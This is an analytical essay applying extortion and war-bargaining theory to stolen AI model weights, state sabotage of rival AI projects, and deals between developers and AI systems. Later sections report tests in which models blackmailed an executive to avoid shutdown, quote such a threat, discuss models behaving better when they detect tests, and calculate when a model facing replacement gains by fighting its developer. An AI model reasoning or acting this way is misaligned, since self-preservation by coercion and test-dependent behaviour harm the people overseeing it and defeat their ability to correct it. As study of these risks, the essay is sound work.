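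|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | $20 million |
| 20% | 1.22 | $16.4 million |
| 50% | 1.82 | $11 million |
| 80% | 3.57 | $5.6 million |
| 100% | 10.00 | $2 million |

Equal demands are a simplification. After the first payment, the thief knows the developer is willing to pay, so he may ask for more the second time. But the model loses value as it ages, which could lower later demands. If each demand is half the size of the one before, a 50% chance of a repeat raises the expected total to only 1.29 times the first payment, and the limit is $15.5 million.

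The developer could also plan to pay once and refuse the next demand. This would buy a year's delay, which may be worth having if the model will be out of date by then. But the thief may guess this plan and ask for the whole sum at the start.

### Reputation in place of proof

A gang that extorts many victims has something to lose by cheating one of them. Suppose it collects $10 million a year in payments for silence, and would lose all of it if victims stopped believing that it deletes their files. At a discount factor of 0.9, the income from next year onwards is worth $90 million today, so the gang would be better off keeping its promise than giving up that income to sell one model to a rival for $30 million.

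That calculation assumes the gang expects to stay in business. If there is an even chance each year that the police break it up or its members fall out, the future income is worth only about $8 million, and selling the model is the better choice.

A betrayal also damages the gang's reputation only if victims find out about it. If the gang thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that word of a quiet sale would get around, it risks losing $9 million on average to gain $30 million. Reputation is better suited to making threats believable. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) shows that a long-lived extorter who faces a series of targets can make threats credible by building a reputation for punishing those who refuse. Later targets can see the punishment because anyone can download a published file. After a promised deletion, they learn only that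 the file hasn't turned up so far, which is equally true if the gang has sold it to a buyer who keeps quiet. Meurs and colleagues cite a model by Li and Liao in which criminals earn more by selling the stolen data than they would from the reputation gained by deleting it.

Gangs nevertheless seek publicity to convince victims that they will delete stolen data once paid, the researcher Max Smeets argued in a talk summarised by the security company SentinelOne. He said that news coverage and security companies' reports reinforce this trust. A gang must keep its name to benefit from the publicity. GuidePoint Security's *Awkward adolescence* concludes from the company's own casework that small, opportunistic groups without an established identity are much more likely to deceive victims and extort them again. GuidePoint sells help with such attacks and its judgement rests partly on internal data,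 but the theory predicts this pattern.

A gang can escape a bad reputation by adopting a new name. Cheating then loses it at most the cost of rebuilding trust, which may be far less than $90 million. A developer dealing with an unknown name can't tell whether the people behind it are new to extortion or have just dropped a discredited name.

The promise is even harder to believe when a gang has partners who may hold their own copies. ITPro's *The rise of double extortion ransomware* describes how many gangs lease their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the profits. The affiliate who broke in may have a copy that the core group never sees. If he sells it, the group's reputation suffers while he moves on to another group. Suppose three people hold copies and each has an independent 20% chance of leaking his after a payment. The chance that at least one copy leaks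 is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, even though each person is fairly reliable.

A reputation is also worthless to someone who will have no more victims. A gang may retire without telling anyone, and the weights of a leading model could easily be the most valuable thing it ever steals. If a foreign government offers $150 million for them, the gang would gain most by accepting and closing down, even if it has kept its word to everyone else. A record of kept promises over hospital files or customer lists is therefore weak evidence of what the same people would do with a model. The single thief in the running example has no such record.

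### Double extortion and bluffing

Most of what researchers know about payments for silence comes from double extortion, in which a gang copies and locks a victim's files, then demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private. According to Meurs and colleagues, the gang Maze started the practice in November 2019. Maze used a public website to expose victims who refused to pay. It claimed to delete the data of those who paid, but gave no conclusive proof.

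Meurs and colleagues studied 452 attacks, most of them reported to the Dutch police. In about half, they couldn't tell whether the criminals had taken any data. Victims paid more often when a theft was likely (37.5%, against 28.9%). The average first demand was about €3 million with a theft and €470,000 without one. Negotiation reduced the demand by 40% when there was a theft and by 70% when there wasn't. Gangs that copy files may also choose richer victims, so the theft may not explain the whole difference.

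Victims pay more when they believe their data has been stolen, so gangs have a reason to lie about having it. The researchers model this as a signalling game, in which one side knows a fact and the other can only judge by what the first side does. The criminal knows whether he has the data and decides whether to send evidence, such as a list of files. The victim decides whether to pay. Faking the evidence costs more than producing it honestly, and the result depends on how much more.

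The model applies to the developer, which has its own copy of the weights and would pay only for silence. Suppose that silence is worth $20 million to the developer, that paying involves $2 million in legal costs, and that the developer sees an even chance that the thief is bluffing. If a bluffer can cheaply produce the same evidence as a real thief, the developer learns nothing from the evidence. Silence is then worth $10 million to it on average, so after legal costs it will pay either of them at most $8 million. If faking the evidence costs more than $18 million, only a real thief will send it, and he can charge almost $18 million.

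Using realistic values for ordinary companies, Meurs and colleagues find that criminals are likely to claim a theft whether or not one took place. They also warn that making false claims more costly can have unintended consequences. In the example, deterring false claims would stop the developer from paying criminals who had stolen nothing, but it would let real thieves charge $10 million more.

Evidence can also work against the person who sends it. One victim in the Dutch records looked through the gang's list of files, decided the files weren't important and refused to pay, and the gang published them. Another victim had backups and paid only to keep its customers' data private, which put it in much the same position as a developer whose weights have been stolen.

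However, this model assumes that the criminal, who may lie about having taken the data, will stay silent once paid. With model weights, by contrast, the developer can check that the theft is real but remains uncertain about q, and the thief's evidence does not reduce that uncertainty.

### What silence is worth if open models catch up

So far, D has been fixed at $100 million. But even a perfectly kept promise protects the developer only until someone else releases an equally good model. Many companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their progress limits how much the promise can be worth.

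The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as a model Anthropic had released in February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one from the previous November. The research group Epoch AI uses its own measures. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months in general ability since January. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber abilities at 6 to 7 months as of October, based on GLM-5.3.

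Suppose the developer's $100 million loss would build up evenly over two years as customers left for the free copy. If an equally good open model will appear in six months, those customers will leave then anyway, so a release today costs the developer only the first six months of losses, or $25 million. With p − q still at 0.2, the most it would pay falls from $20 million to $5 million. A lag of four months gives $3.3 million, and one of seven months gives $5.8 million. Repeat demands also matter less, because after a year the thief has nothing left to threaten with.

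These lags are averages over the models that the two bodies tested, and several things could make the wait longer. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The result also covers only cyber abilities, so it can't be applied to biological weapons. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the difference may partly reflect worse-performing copies of the open models. The lags are also measured from the closed model's release, so open models may need longer to match a model stolen before then.

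Other evidence suggests a shorter wait. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat the best publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known security flaws but trailed them at developing working attacks. Companies' tests of their own products call for some skepticism, and Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. Still, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack, which means an attacker would not need stolen weights to do this.

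The lag reduces the value of silence to the developer more than it does to the public. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. An early release takes that time away. If the copy is released in the autumn, a hospital network that would have been secure by the spring may be open to attack, and the arrival of an equally capable open model in the spring doesn't undo the harm. So a government might value six months of silence highly even when the developer would pay only a few million dollars for it.

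### The developer's own promises

The thief has reasons to distrust the developer, too. He may want it to promise not to trace him, call the police or sue. Like Schelling's captive, the developer will readily agree while the thief holds the file, but will have little reason to keep its word once he gives up that leverage. Catching him might recover the money, discourage other thieves and reveal whether any copies remain.

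The developer can't grant some of what he wants. Police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom to pursue, and they may learn of the theft from a bank, an employee or another victim. The developer can waive its right to sue, but courts generally won't enforce a waiver signed under threat. The developer may also have a legal duty to report the breach, whatever it has promised.

The thief's fear of prosecution gives him another reason to keep a copy. Suppose being prosecuted would be as bad for him as losing $10 million. If he deletes the file, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will have him prosecuted. If he keeps it and tells the developer he would publish it in revenge, he thinks the chance is 20%. The copy is then worth $3 million to him as insurance, even if he doesn't want to sell it or demand more money.

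Keeping a copy would give the thief leverage to hold the developer to its side of the deal, just as the captive's confession would give Schelling's kidnapper leverage to keep the captive silent. But the thief has promised to destroy the copy. Once he deletes it, he has to trust the developer to keep its word. If he keeps it instead, the developer has to trust him not to use it.

If the developer knows which employee stole the weights, that employee has more reason to keep a copy than an anonymous outsider would. The outsider can hope never to be identified, whatever the developer has promised, but only that promise protects the employee.

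## Theory: deals that change who is stronger

When a developer pays a thief for silence, it loses money but is otherwise about as strong as before. Other concessions weaken the side that makes them. Suppose a ministry demands a model's weights and promises to leave the developer alone afterwards. Once the developer has handed them over, it has little left to withhold when the ministry makes its next demand. It may therefore prefer to fight now, even if the fight is damaging.

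Political scientists developed the theory of such deals to explain wars between states. It applies whenever two sides can fight and neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. Between a developer and a ministry, the fight might be a lawsuit or a blacklisting.

### Why costly fights happen at all

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins by asking why people and states fight when both sides could do better by agreeing. For example, two people might have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Agreeing would save them $40 in total.

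One of Fearon's answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate that strength. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 can give both that much. His other main answer is the commitment problem, which also kept Schelling's kidnapper from freeing his captive.

Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, though he doubted that they explain many wars. A dispute over control of an AI system might look like one of these. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that even when the thing can't be divided, the two sides could draw lots, with the same odds that a fight would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser may refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is of little use if the loser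 can still go to court.

More information doesn't always help the two sides reach a deal. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Similarly, a developer that learned exactly what a ministry planned to do with its model might resist harder.

### When one side is gaining strength

Suppose two sides share something worth $10 million a year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the stream is worth $100 million today. Either side can start a fight that settles ownership for good but destroys a tenth of the value. One side is getting stronger, with a 30% chance of winning a fight this year and a higher chance from next year on. The declining side proposes how to divide each year's $10 million.

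Write δ for the discount factor, d for the fraction that a fight destroys, and p1 and p2 for the rising side's chance of winning now and later. Measured in units of one year's income, a fight now is worth this much to the declining side:

(1 − p1)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

If it doesn't fight, the most it can get this year is everything, or 1. From next year it must leave the rising side at least p2(1 − d) a year, because the rising side could get that much by fighting. The best possible deal is therefore worth

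1 + δ[1 − p2(1 − d)] / (1 − δ)

The declining side fights if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for a fight:

(1 − d)(1 − p1 + δp2) > 1

In the example, δ is 0.9, d is 0.1 and p1 is 0.3. The result then depends on p2:

| Rising side's later chance of winning | Left side of the condition | Fighting now is worth | Best deal is worth | Result |
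|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.95 | $63 million | $67.6 million | a deal exists |
| 46% | about 1 | $63 million | about $63 million | break-even |
| 80% | 1.28 | $63 million | $35.2 million | the declining side fights |

Even in the last case, both sides would gain from a deal that lasted. If the declining side got $6.5 million a year forever and the rising side got $3.5 million, these shares would be worth $65 million and $35 million today. Fighting now would give them $63 million and $27 million. But a year later the rising side could get $72 million by fighting, so it would no longer settle for $35 million. Both sides can foresee this, so the declining side fights at once.

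A single large payment could solve the problem. The declining side needs $37.8 million this year to make peace worthwhile, but the year's income is only $10 million. If the rising side could borrow the other $27.8 million against its future income, both sides would do better than if they fought. States have trouble borrowing that much to pay off a rival, and a young AI company facing a larger competitor might have the same trouble.

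Powell's general rule is that fighting breaks out when one side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds the total both sides would save by not fighting. In the example, avoiding a fight saves $10 million. When p2 is 80%, being able to fight becomes worth $37.8 million more to the rising side, in today's money. When p2 is 40%, the increase is only $5.4 million, and the peace holds.

Fearon stresses that the declining side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great influence over the price of oil. A government may fear a foreign AI project for the same reason, even if it never expects an attack.

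History only partly supports the model. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army and accepted a serious risk of war. But Fearon notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he thinks the shift in power made war more likely but did not cause it alone. The model also treats each side as a single person. Powell shows that leaders may fight even when settling would be better for their country, if winning would help them stay in office. The head of a company might likewise refuse a settlement that would be good for the company because the board would see it as weakness.

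### Handing over a source of strength

Sometimes the concession itself causes the shift in power. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more. Ukraine and Libya faced a similar worry when they gave up nuclear weapons or the means to build them.

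Concessions of this kind do not always lead to war. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell reworks, the two sides never fight if each small concession makes the side receiving it only slightly stronger. The stronger side asks for a little more each time, always stopping just short of what would make the weaker side resist, so the weaker side avoids war but gives up more and more.

Fighting becomes possible if a small concession causes a sudden jump in the other side's strength, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. In Powell's version, if both sides are patient, the concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that a fight destroys. If a fight destroys a tenth of the value, the minimum is about 11 percentage points.

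A model's weights resemble the mountain pass more than the farmland around it, because handing them over changes the two sides' relative strength all at once and the developer can't take them back. A developer can instead widen a ministry's account access in steps that each change relative strength only a little, and cut off access if the ministry breaks the agreement. So a developer might agree to run its model for a ministry under almost any conditions but go to court to avoid giving up a copy. Staged access is also risky, since the ministry may come to depend on the model and then find it easier to justify seizing it.

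### Why weak targets refuse strong challengers

Powerful states usually make demands of much weaker ones, but the weaker states often refuse. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that they refuse because of the reputation they would get from giving in. In a commentary for H-Diplo/ISSF, he writes that targets fight to deter later demands from powerful states that can't credibly promise restraint. A strong challenger that has won one concession can easily threaten again, while a weak one may be unable to.

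Suppose a ministry demands a change that would cost a developer $20 million, and refusing would mean a legal fight costing $25 million. If this were the only demand, the developer should comply. But if complying would also raise the chance of a later $20 million demand by 50 percentage points, the expected cost of complying rises by $10 million to $30 million, so the developer refuses.

The ministry could still succeed by reducing the demand to less than $15 million, or by pairing the original demand with a contract worth more than $5 million. In *Goliath's Curse*, challengers that recognise the target's concern for its reputation can offset it in this way. Sechser argues that strong states often misjudge this concern because military strength makes their information problems worse. A ministry used to compliant suppliers could make the same mistake with a developer.

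Reputation can also be a reason to give in. Treisman (2004) points out that a state that fights one challenger uses up resources it may need against others, so appeasing one can help it deter the rest. A developer that spends $25 million resisting a minor demand may not have enough left to fight an order to hand over its weights. Whether it should resist depends partly on how many other challengers are watching and how much the fight would cost.

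It also matters whether a threat is meant to prevent an action or to force one. Political scientists call the first deterrence and the second compellence. Scholars widely think compellence is harder, and Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* reviews their reasons. One, from the political scientist Barry Posen, is that yielding to a demand for action invites further predation, while leaving things as they are does not. Another is that a demand for action is more likely to offend the target's sense of honour. An order to shut down an existing model should therefore meet more resistance than a warning not to build one.

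### When a stronger threat weakens the promise

In Sechser's theory, a developer refuses because it expects another demand. A developer may also refuse because it expects punishment even if it complies, and a stronger threat can add to that fear. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

In the running example, the developer's limit of (p − q)D came to $20 million. Suppose the thief tries to make his threat more convincing by giving copies of the weights to several associates, with instructions to publish on Friday unless he calls them off. The developer now thinks release after a refusal is 90% likely, so p rises from 60% to 90%. But it also doubts that every associate will obey if it pays, so q rises from 40% to 80%. The most it will pay falls to $10 million, even though the threat is more convincing.

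The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes a coercive assurance from telling another state that one means it no harm. A coercive assurance therefore doesn't have to express goodwill, and evidence that the coercer can stop the punishment helps more than friendly words. Pauly finds that such assurances were effective in the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme.

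A government's difficulty is often that several of its bodies can punish the same company. A defence ministry may promise not to blacklist a developer that opens its model to the military, but prosecutors, the legislature and the next administration can still act against the developer. The ministry would have to bring those bodies into the deal or show that it controls them. If the government demands a confession, such as a list of past security failures, the developer also has to worry about supplying evidence against itself. Officials can reduce that worry by showing how much they already know.

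### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The largest application of these ideas to AI concerns states. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might give the first state to build it a lasting military advantage. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before any state gains that advantage, mostly because of the commitment problem. The leading state could promise not to exploit its advantage, but nobody could enforce the promise once the state had gained it.

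Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states prevent such a bid by threatening to sabotage it. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. A rival would have reason to act because the project might succeed and leave other states at its owner's mercy, or because its owner might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

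They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger the halt, and because no one can yet verify that the other side has stopped. They also reject a secretive American project to build superintelligence first, because satellites would easily spot the facility and China would have strong reason to attack it before the project succeeded.

Powell's condition supports their view that a rival would be tempted to act. If δ stays at 0.9 and p1 at 0.3, but superintelligence raises the leader's later chance of winning to 95%, the condition holds even if a fight would destroy 35% of everything at stake. Sabotage would normally destroy much less than war, which makes conflict more likely in this model. If sabotage destroyed only 2% of the value at stake, a rise in the leader's chance from 30% to 36% would be enough to provoke it.

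But a fight in Powell's model settles the matter for good, whereas sabotage may only delay a project. If the leader can rebuild its data centre in a year, the rival gains a year and then has to strike again. This makes sabotage less attractive than the calculation suggests. The rival must also keep up the threat for as long as anyone might try to build the capability, and Powell shows that the cost of doing so can become a reason for war. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

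MAIM also depends on states finding out what their rivals are doing. Suppose a secret project would be worth $50 billion to a state if it succeeded, but would lose the state $20 billion if a rival found and sabotaged it. The project is worth trying unless the chance of discovery is above 71%. If success would be worth $500 billion, the chance has to be above 96%. Detection therefore has to be more reliable when the prize is larger. Satellites can spot a large data centre more easily than an improvement in the software running inside it.

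Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They describe preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical task, but monitoring rival projects and setting thresholds for escalation as open-ended problems. Their suggestions include greater transparency about data centres, clear warnings about how each side would escalate, and building the centres far from cities.

Sabotage also has to be possible without being too easy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that if it were easy enough, states could simply sabotage their rivals' projects, and describes the stability of a system of threats as highly uncertain. At the other extreme, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable a well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack. If such projects became hard to sabotage by means other than ballistic attack, only that threat would remain,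 and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state that improved its security to prevent theft of its model weights might therefore make a missile attack more likely.

The assurance dilemma is a further problem. A state that has hidden malicious code in a rival's data centres can make a very believable threat, but the rival has to wonder whether the code will stay inactive if it keeps its AI below the agreed limit. The state can't easily show the rival the code, because the rival would then remove it. If a project is already under way when the warning comes, the state is demanding that the rival stop, which is compellence and so harder than deterrence.

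Fearon also mentions that a rising state can avoid attack by limiting its new strength or sharing the source of it, as European powers sometimes did when they let others make gains to match their own. With AI, a state could give its rival a copy of its model. That would make the two more equal in strength, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal a dangerous model from.

### Deals between a developer and an AI system

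A developer may also want to make a deal with an AI system it has built. Suppose the developer suspects that a model is hiding aims nobody intended, and offers not to delete the model if it reveals them. The model might do better by accepting than by trying to escape, and the developer would learn about a danger early, but each would have to rely on the other's promise.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list commitment and trust among the main sources of risk in systems with many AI agents. They warn that a lack of credible commitments can prevent humans and AI systems from reaching outcomes that would benefit both. The theory of war shows how that could happen if a model acts as though it has aims and weighs the consequences of pursuing them. Some models have resorted to blackmail in tests, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously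 but weak evidence about how a more capable system would bargain.

Either the developer or the AI model could be the side losing strength. If AI systems keep gaining abilities and access, the developer is the declining side and has reason to restrict or retrain a model now, even if a lasting deal would be better for both. But any particular model may be declining too, because its developer will soon have better monitoring tools and a newer model to replace it. That model has reason to act before it loses the chance.

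Suppose control over the model's work is worth $10 million a year, a fight would destroy a tenth of the value, and the developer will be certain to win from next year on. If the model has a 5% chance of winning now, fighting is worth $4.5 million to it. A believable deal could be worth up to $19 million to it, so there is room for agreement. If its chance is 30%, fighting is worth $27 million, more than any believable deal. Fighting and the best believable deal are worth the same to the model when its chance is about 21%. If these assumptions are roughly right, a developer should try to make deals while its models are still weak.

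Agreement is harder when moving first gives an advantage. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the loser is dead. A developer can shut down a model without warning, and a model able to copy itself elsewhere could also act without warning. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), restating Powell, describe the choice as striking first or letting the advantage pass to the opponent. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the disputed value, no division is safe when moving first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. Fearon adds that even in 1914 leaders did not reason purely in this way, so first-move advantages probably worsen other disputes more often than they cause fights on their own.

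The developer's promise is hard to believe for more ordinary reasons. A model can't sue, so the developer lacks what Schelling called the "right" to be sued, which helps make a promise credible. The developer also controls almost everything the model sees and can test it with invented situations. An invented offer may look exactly like a real one, so a model that expects a trick has little reason to confess.

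A developer could try to earn trust by keeping a public record of its promises to its models and whether it kept them. It could mark genuine offers and never use the mark in a test. It could also give money to independent trustees, who would spend it on things the model wanted if the model kept its side of the deal. This would make it harder for the developer to cheat, but the model would still need a way to check that the trustees and the money existed.

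Each of these measures has a drawback. Promising never to fake a certain kind of offer prevents the developer from testing how its models respond to that offer. Rewarding confessions may lead a model to report aims it doesn't have. Keeping a model instead of deleting it leaves a file that someone could steal or switch back on. Some systems may also have aims that no developer could responsibly satisfy, such as freedom from human control.

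The model's promise might be easier to check than a thief's. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the potential transparency of AI agents could help reduce risk. If researchers could reliably read a model's plans from its weights, they could see whether it meant to keep its word, which nobody can do with a human extortionist. But they would have to trust the reading, and a model that could fool it would seem especially honest.

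Making commitments easier also has a danger, because an AI system that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. Hammond and colleagues list threats and extortion among the risks of commitment, along with rigid or mistaken commitments. One remedy they suggest studying is to limit the power to commit.

A law could allow AI systems to own property and sue, which would let a developer make them promises that courts would enforce. But a system with money could hire people and buy computing power, so these rights would also strengthen it in later bargaining. Powell's condition then applies to the law itself, so a developer might accept rights that added a little to a system's power each year but resist a sudden grant of full property rights.

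## Experiments with people and with language models

Powell's condition is the rule that a side losing strength will fight if the coming shift is large enough. Real wars and lawsuits are a poor test of it because nobody can measure how much a leader valued the future or how likely he thought he was to win. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets those numbers and tells them to the players.

### Fighting before the other side grows stronger

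Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), had 72 students play for money in a version of Fearon's model. A computer paired them anonymously, and player A offered player B a share of a dollar. If B accepted, they split the dollar that way and bargained over another if the game continued. If B refused, each paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on, so B knew that A would soon be stronger.

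The students were in two groups of 36. After each round, the game had a 30% chance of continuing in one group and a 70% chance in the other. In the 70% group, refusing the first offer was worth $2.13 to B on average. Accepting was worth at most $1.56, even if A offered the whole dollar, because A could take most of every later dollar, so B should always have refused. In the 30% group, later rounds mattered much less, and B should have accepted any offer above 73 cents.

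Each session went through all the pairings twice. By the second time, B refused this often in the first round:

| First-round offer | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| 50 cents or more | 45% | 61% |
| 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

The students fought more when the future mattered more, as the theory predicts. The difference across all offers is fairly weak evidence, since one that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The difference for offers of 70 cents or more is much stronger evidence. The first time through, the overall refusal rates were almost the same in both groups, so the students seem to have learned from experience.

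They still accepted almost four in ten of the generous offers that they should have refused according to the theory. Caution may explain some of this, because refusing paid more on average but left B with a 30% chance of losing the lottery and ending up 20 cents down.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested a different model, which they also apply to litigation. Their subjects, too, were more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important. Both results run against the common view that people cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other. That view comes mostly from games in which the two sides' relative strength stays the same. A concession that weakens a developer may therefore be harder to obtain for a ministry that will oversee the developer for decades than for one whose powers are about to expire.

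Tingley's students earned about $20 for an hour's work, and he told them nothing about war or politics. They also knew the exact odds, which a developer's board never would. Tingley sees no clear reason why more experienced people would respond to a longer future in the opposite way. That is a fair argument about the direction of the effect, but we can't use it to estimate how often a real board would choose to fight.

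### Refusing money when the offer seems unfair

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so theory predicts that the proposer will keep nearly everything. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* cites several experiments that contradict this prediction.

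Tingley's students almost always refused offers below 50 cents. Refusing those offers paid better on average in his game, so although the refusals look like the same dislike of unfair treatment, they don't show that the students cared about fairness. The refusals of 70 cents or more in the 30% group are better evidence that people turn down deals they should accept, but some of those offers were below the 73 cents at which accepting became worthwhile, and refusing 80 cents cost B only about 7 cents on average.

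The developer in the running example might refuse for the same reason. The most it would pay was $20 million. If the thief asks for $19 million, paying would leave the developer only $1 million better off on average, and its directors might give that up to deny him the $19 million. However, a player in an ultimatum game turns down a gain, while the developer is trying to limit a loss. Anger at a criminal could make refusal more likely than in the laboratory, and fear of a $100 million loss could make it less likely. The directors would also be risking the shareholders' money rather than their own.

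An experiment could resemble the developer's problem more closely than the ransom survey by Hernandez-Castro and colleagues does. Researchers would give people something they valued, threaten to expose it, and let them decide whether to pay for a promise to keep it secret.

### Blackmail by models facing replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of whether AI models would make threats of their own. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to emails at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers discouraged the models from discussing the threat with human co-workers, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving*.

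Many of the models attempted blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted it in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The Decoder notes that the 96% figure for Claude comes from a text-only version of the test, and that the researchers tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models.

The researchers warned against reading these rates as forecasts. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. A model in real use would usually have other options, such as arguing against the shutdown. The tests show that models could find leverage and use it without being told to, but they don't show how often models would do so in ordinary work.

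VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* describes two variations that bear on how to prevent such threats. In one, the researchers told the models that their replacement would pursue the same goals, and some still resorted to blackmail. In the other, they told the models not to use personal affairs as leverage, which cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but was far from enough to prevent it.

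Claude's message to the executive contained an assurance as well as a threat: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The tests didn't measure whether either was credible. A real executive might reason that a model can't send emails after it has been wiped, so it would have to arrange the disclosure beforehand. If he cancelled the wipe, the model would still know about the affair and could make the same threat the next time someone tried to replace it. His position would be much like that of a developer that has paid a thief for silence.

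Test awareness makes the results harder to interpret. In another version, the researchers had Claude judge whether the situation was real. According to VentureBeat, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it judged the situation real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else in a run may have affected both the belief and the behaviour. Even so, a newer model could score better because it behaves better or because it is better at recognising tests.

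Newer Claude models score better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on the problem since then. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios of the same general kind as the test. Because of that similarity, the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. In later experiments, Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This produced the same improvement as training on scenarios closer to the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. Anthropic thinks this improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations because the training material was very different from the test.

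Training a model to follow good rules doesn't always reduce harmful behavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three copies of a small open model, each on a different version of written rules that included honesty and avoiding harm. On a test based on Anthropic's scenarios, two of the resulting models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often.

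In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models from several developers still acted against instructions in staged scenarios. However, they had deliberately searched for such failures and couldn't rule out that the models recognised the tests.

### Threats between models in a nuclear crisis

Anthropic's scenarios ended once a model had made its threat or decided not to. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how the other side responds by having AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

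The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were more consistent than Gemini, which did so only half the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its least aggressive actions, but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its most aggressive ones. Sorting actions by aggressiveness exaggerates this pattern, because an action that goes beyond the announcement is more likely to fall in a more aggressive group. Claude's opponents still rated its announcements "highly credible" about half the time and failed to adjust to the pattern.

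The result illustrates the earlier point about ransomware gangs, that keeping many small promises doesn't show what someone will do when much more is at stake. The comparison is limited, though, because an announcement in a war game isn't a promise made in return for payment.

In more than 300 turns, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, from a minor concession to surrender. The most conciliatory thing they did was return to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of their choices. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time. That fell to 18% when the action was at least as severe as using a battlefield nuclear weapon.

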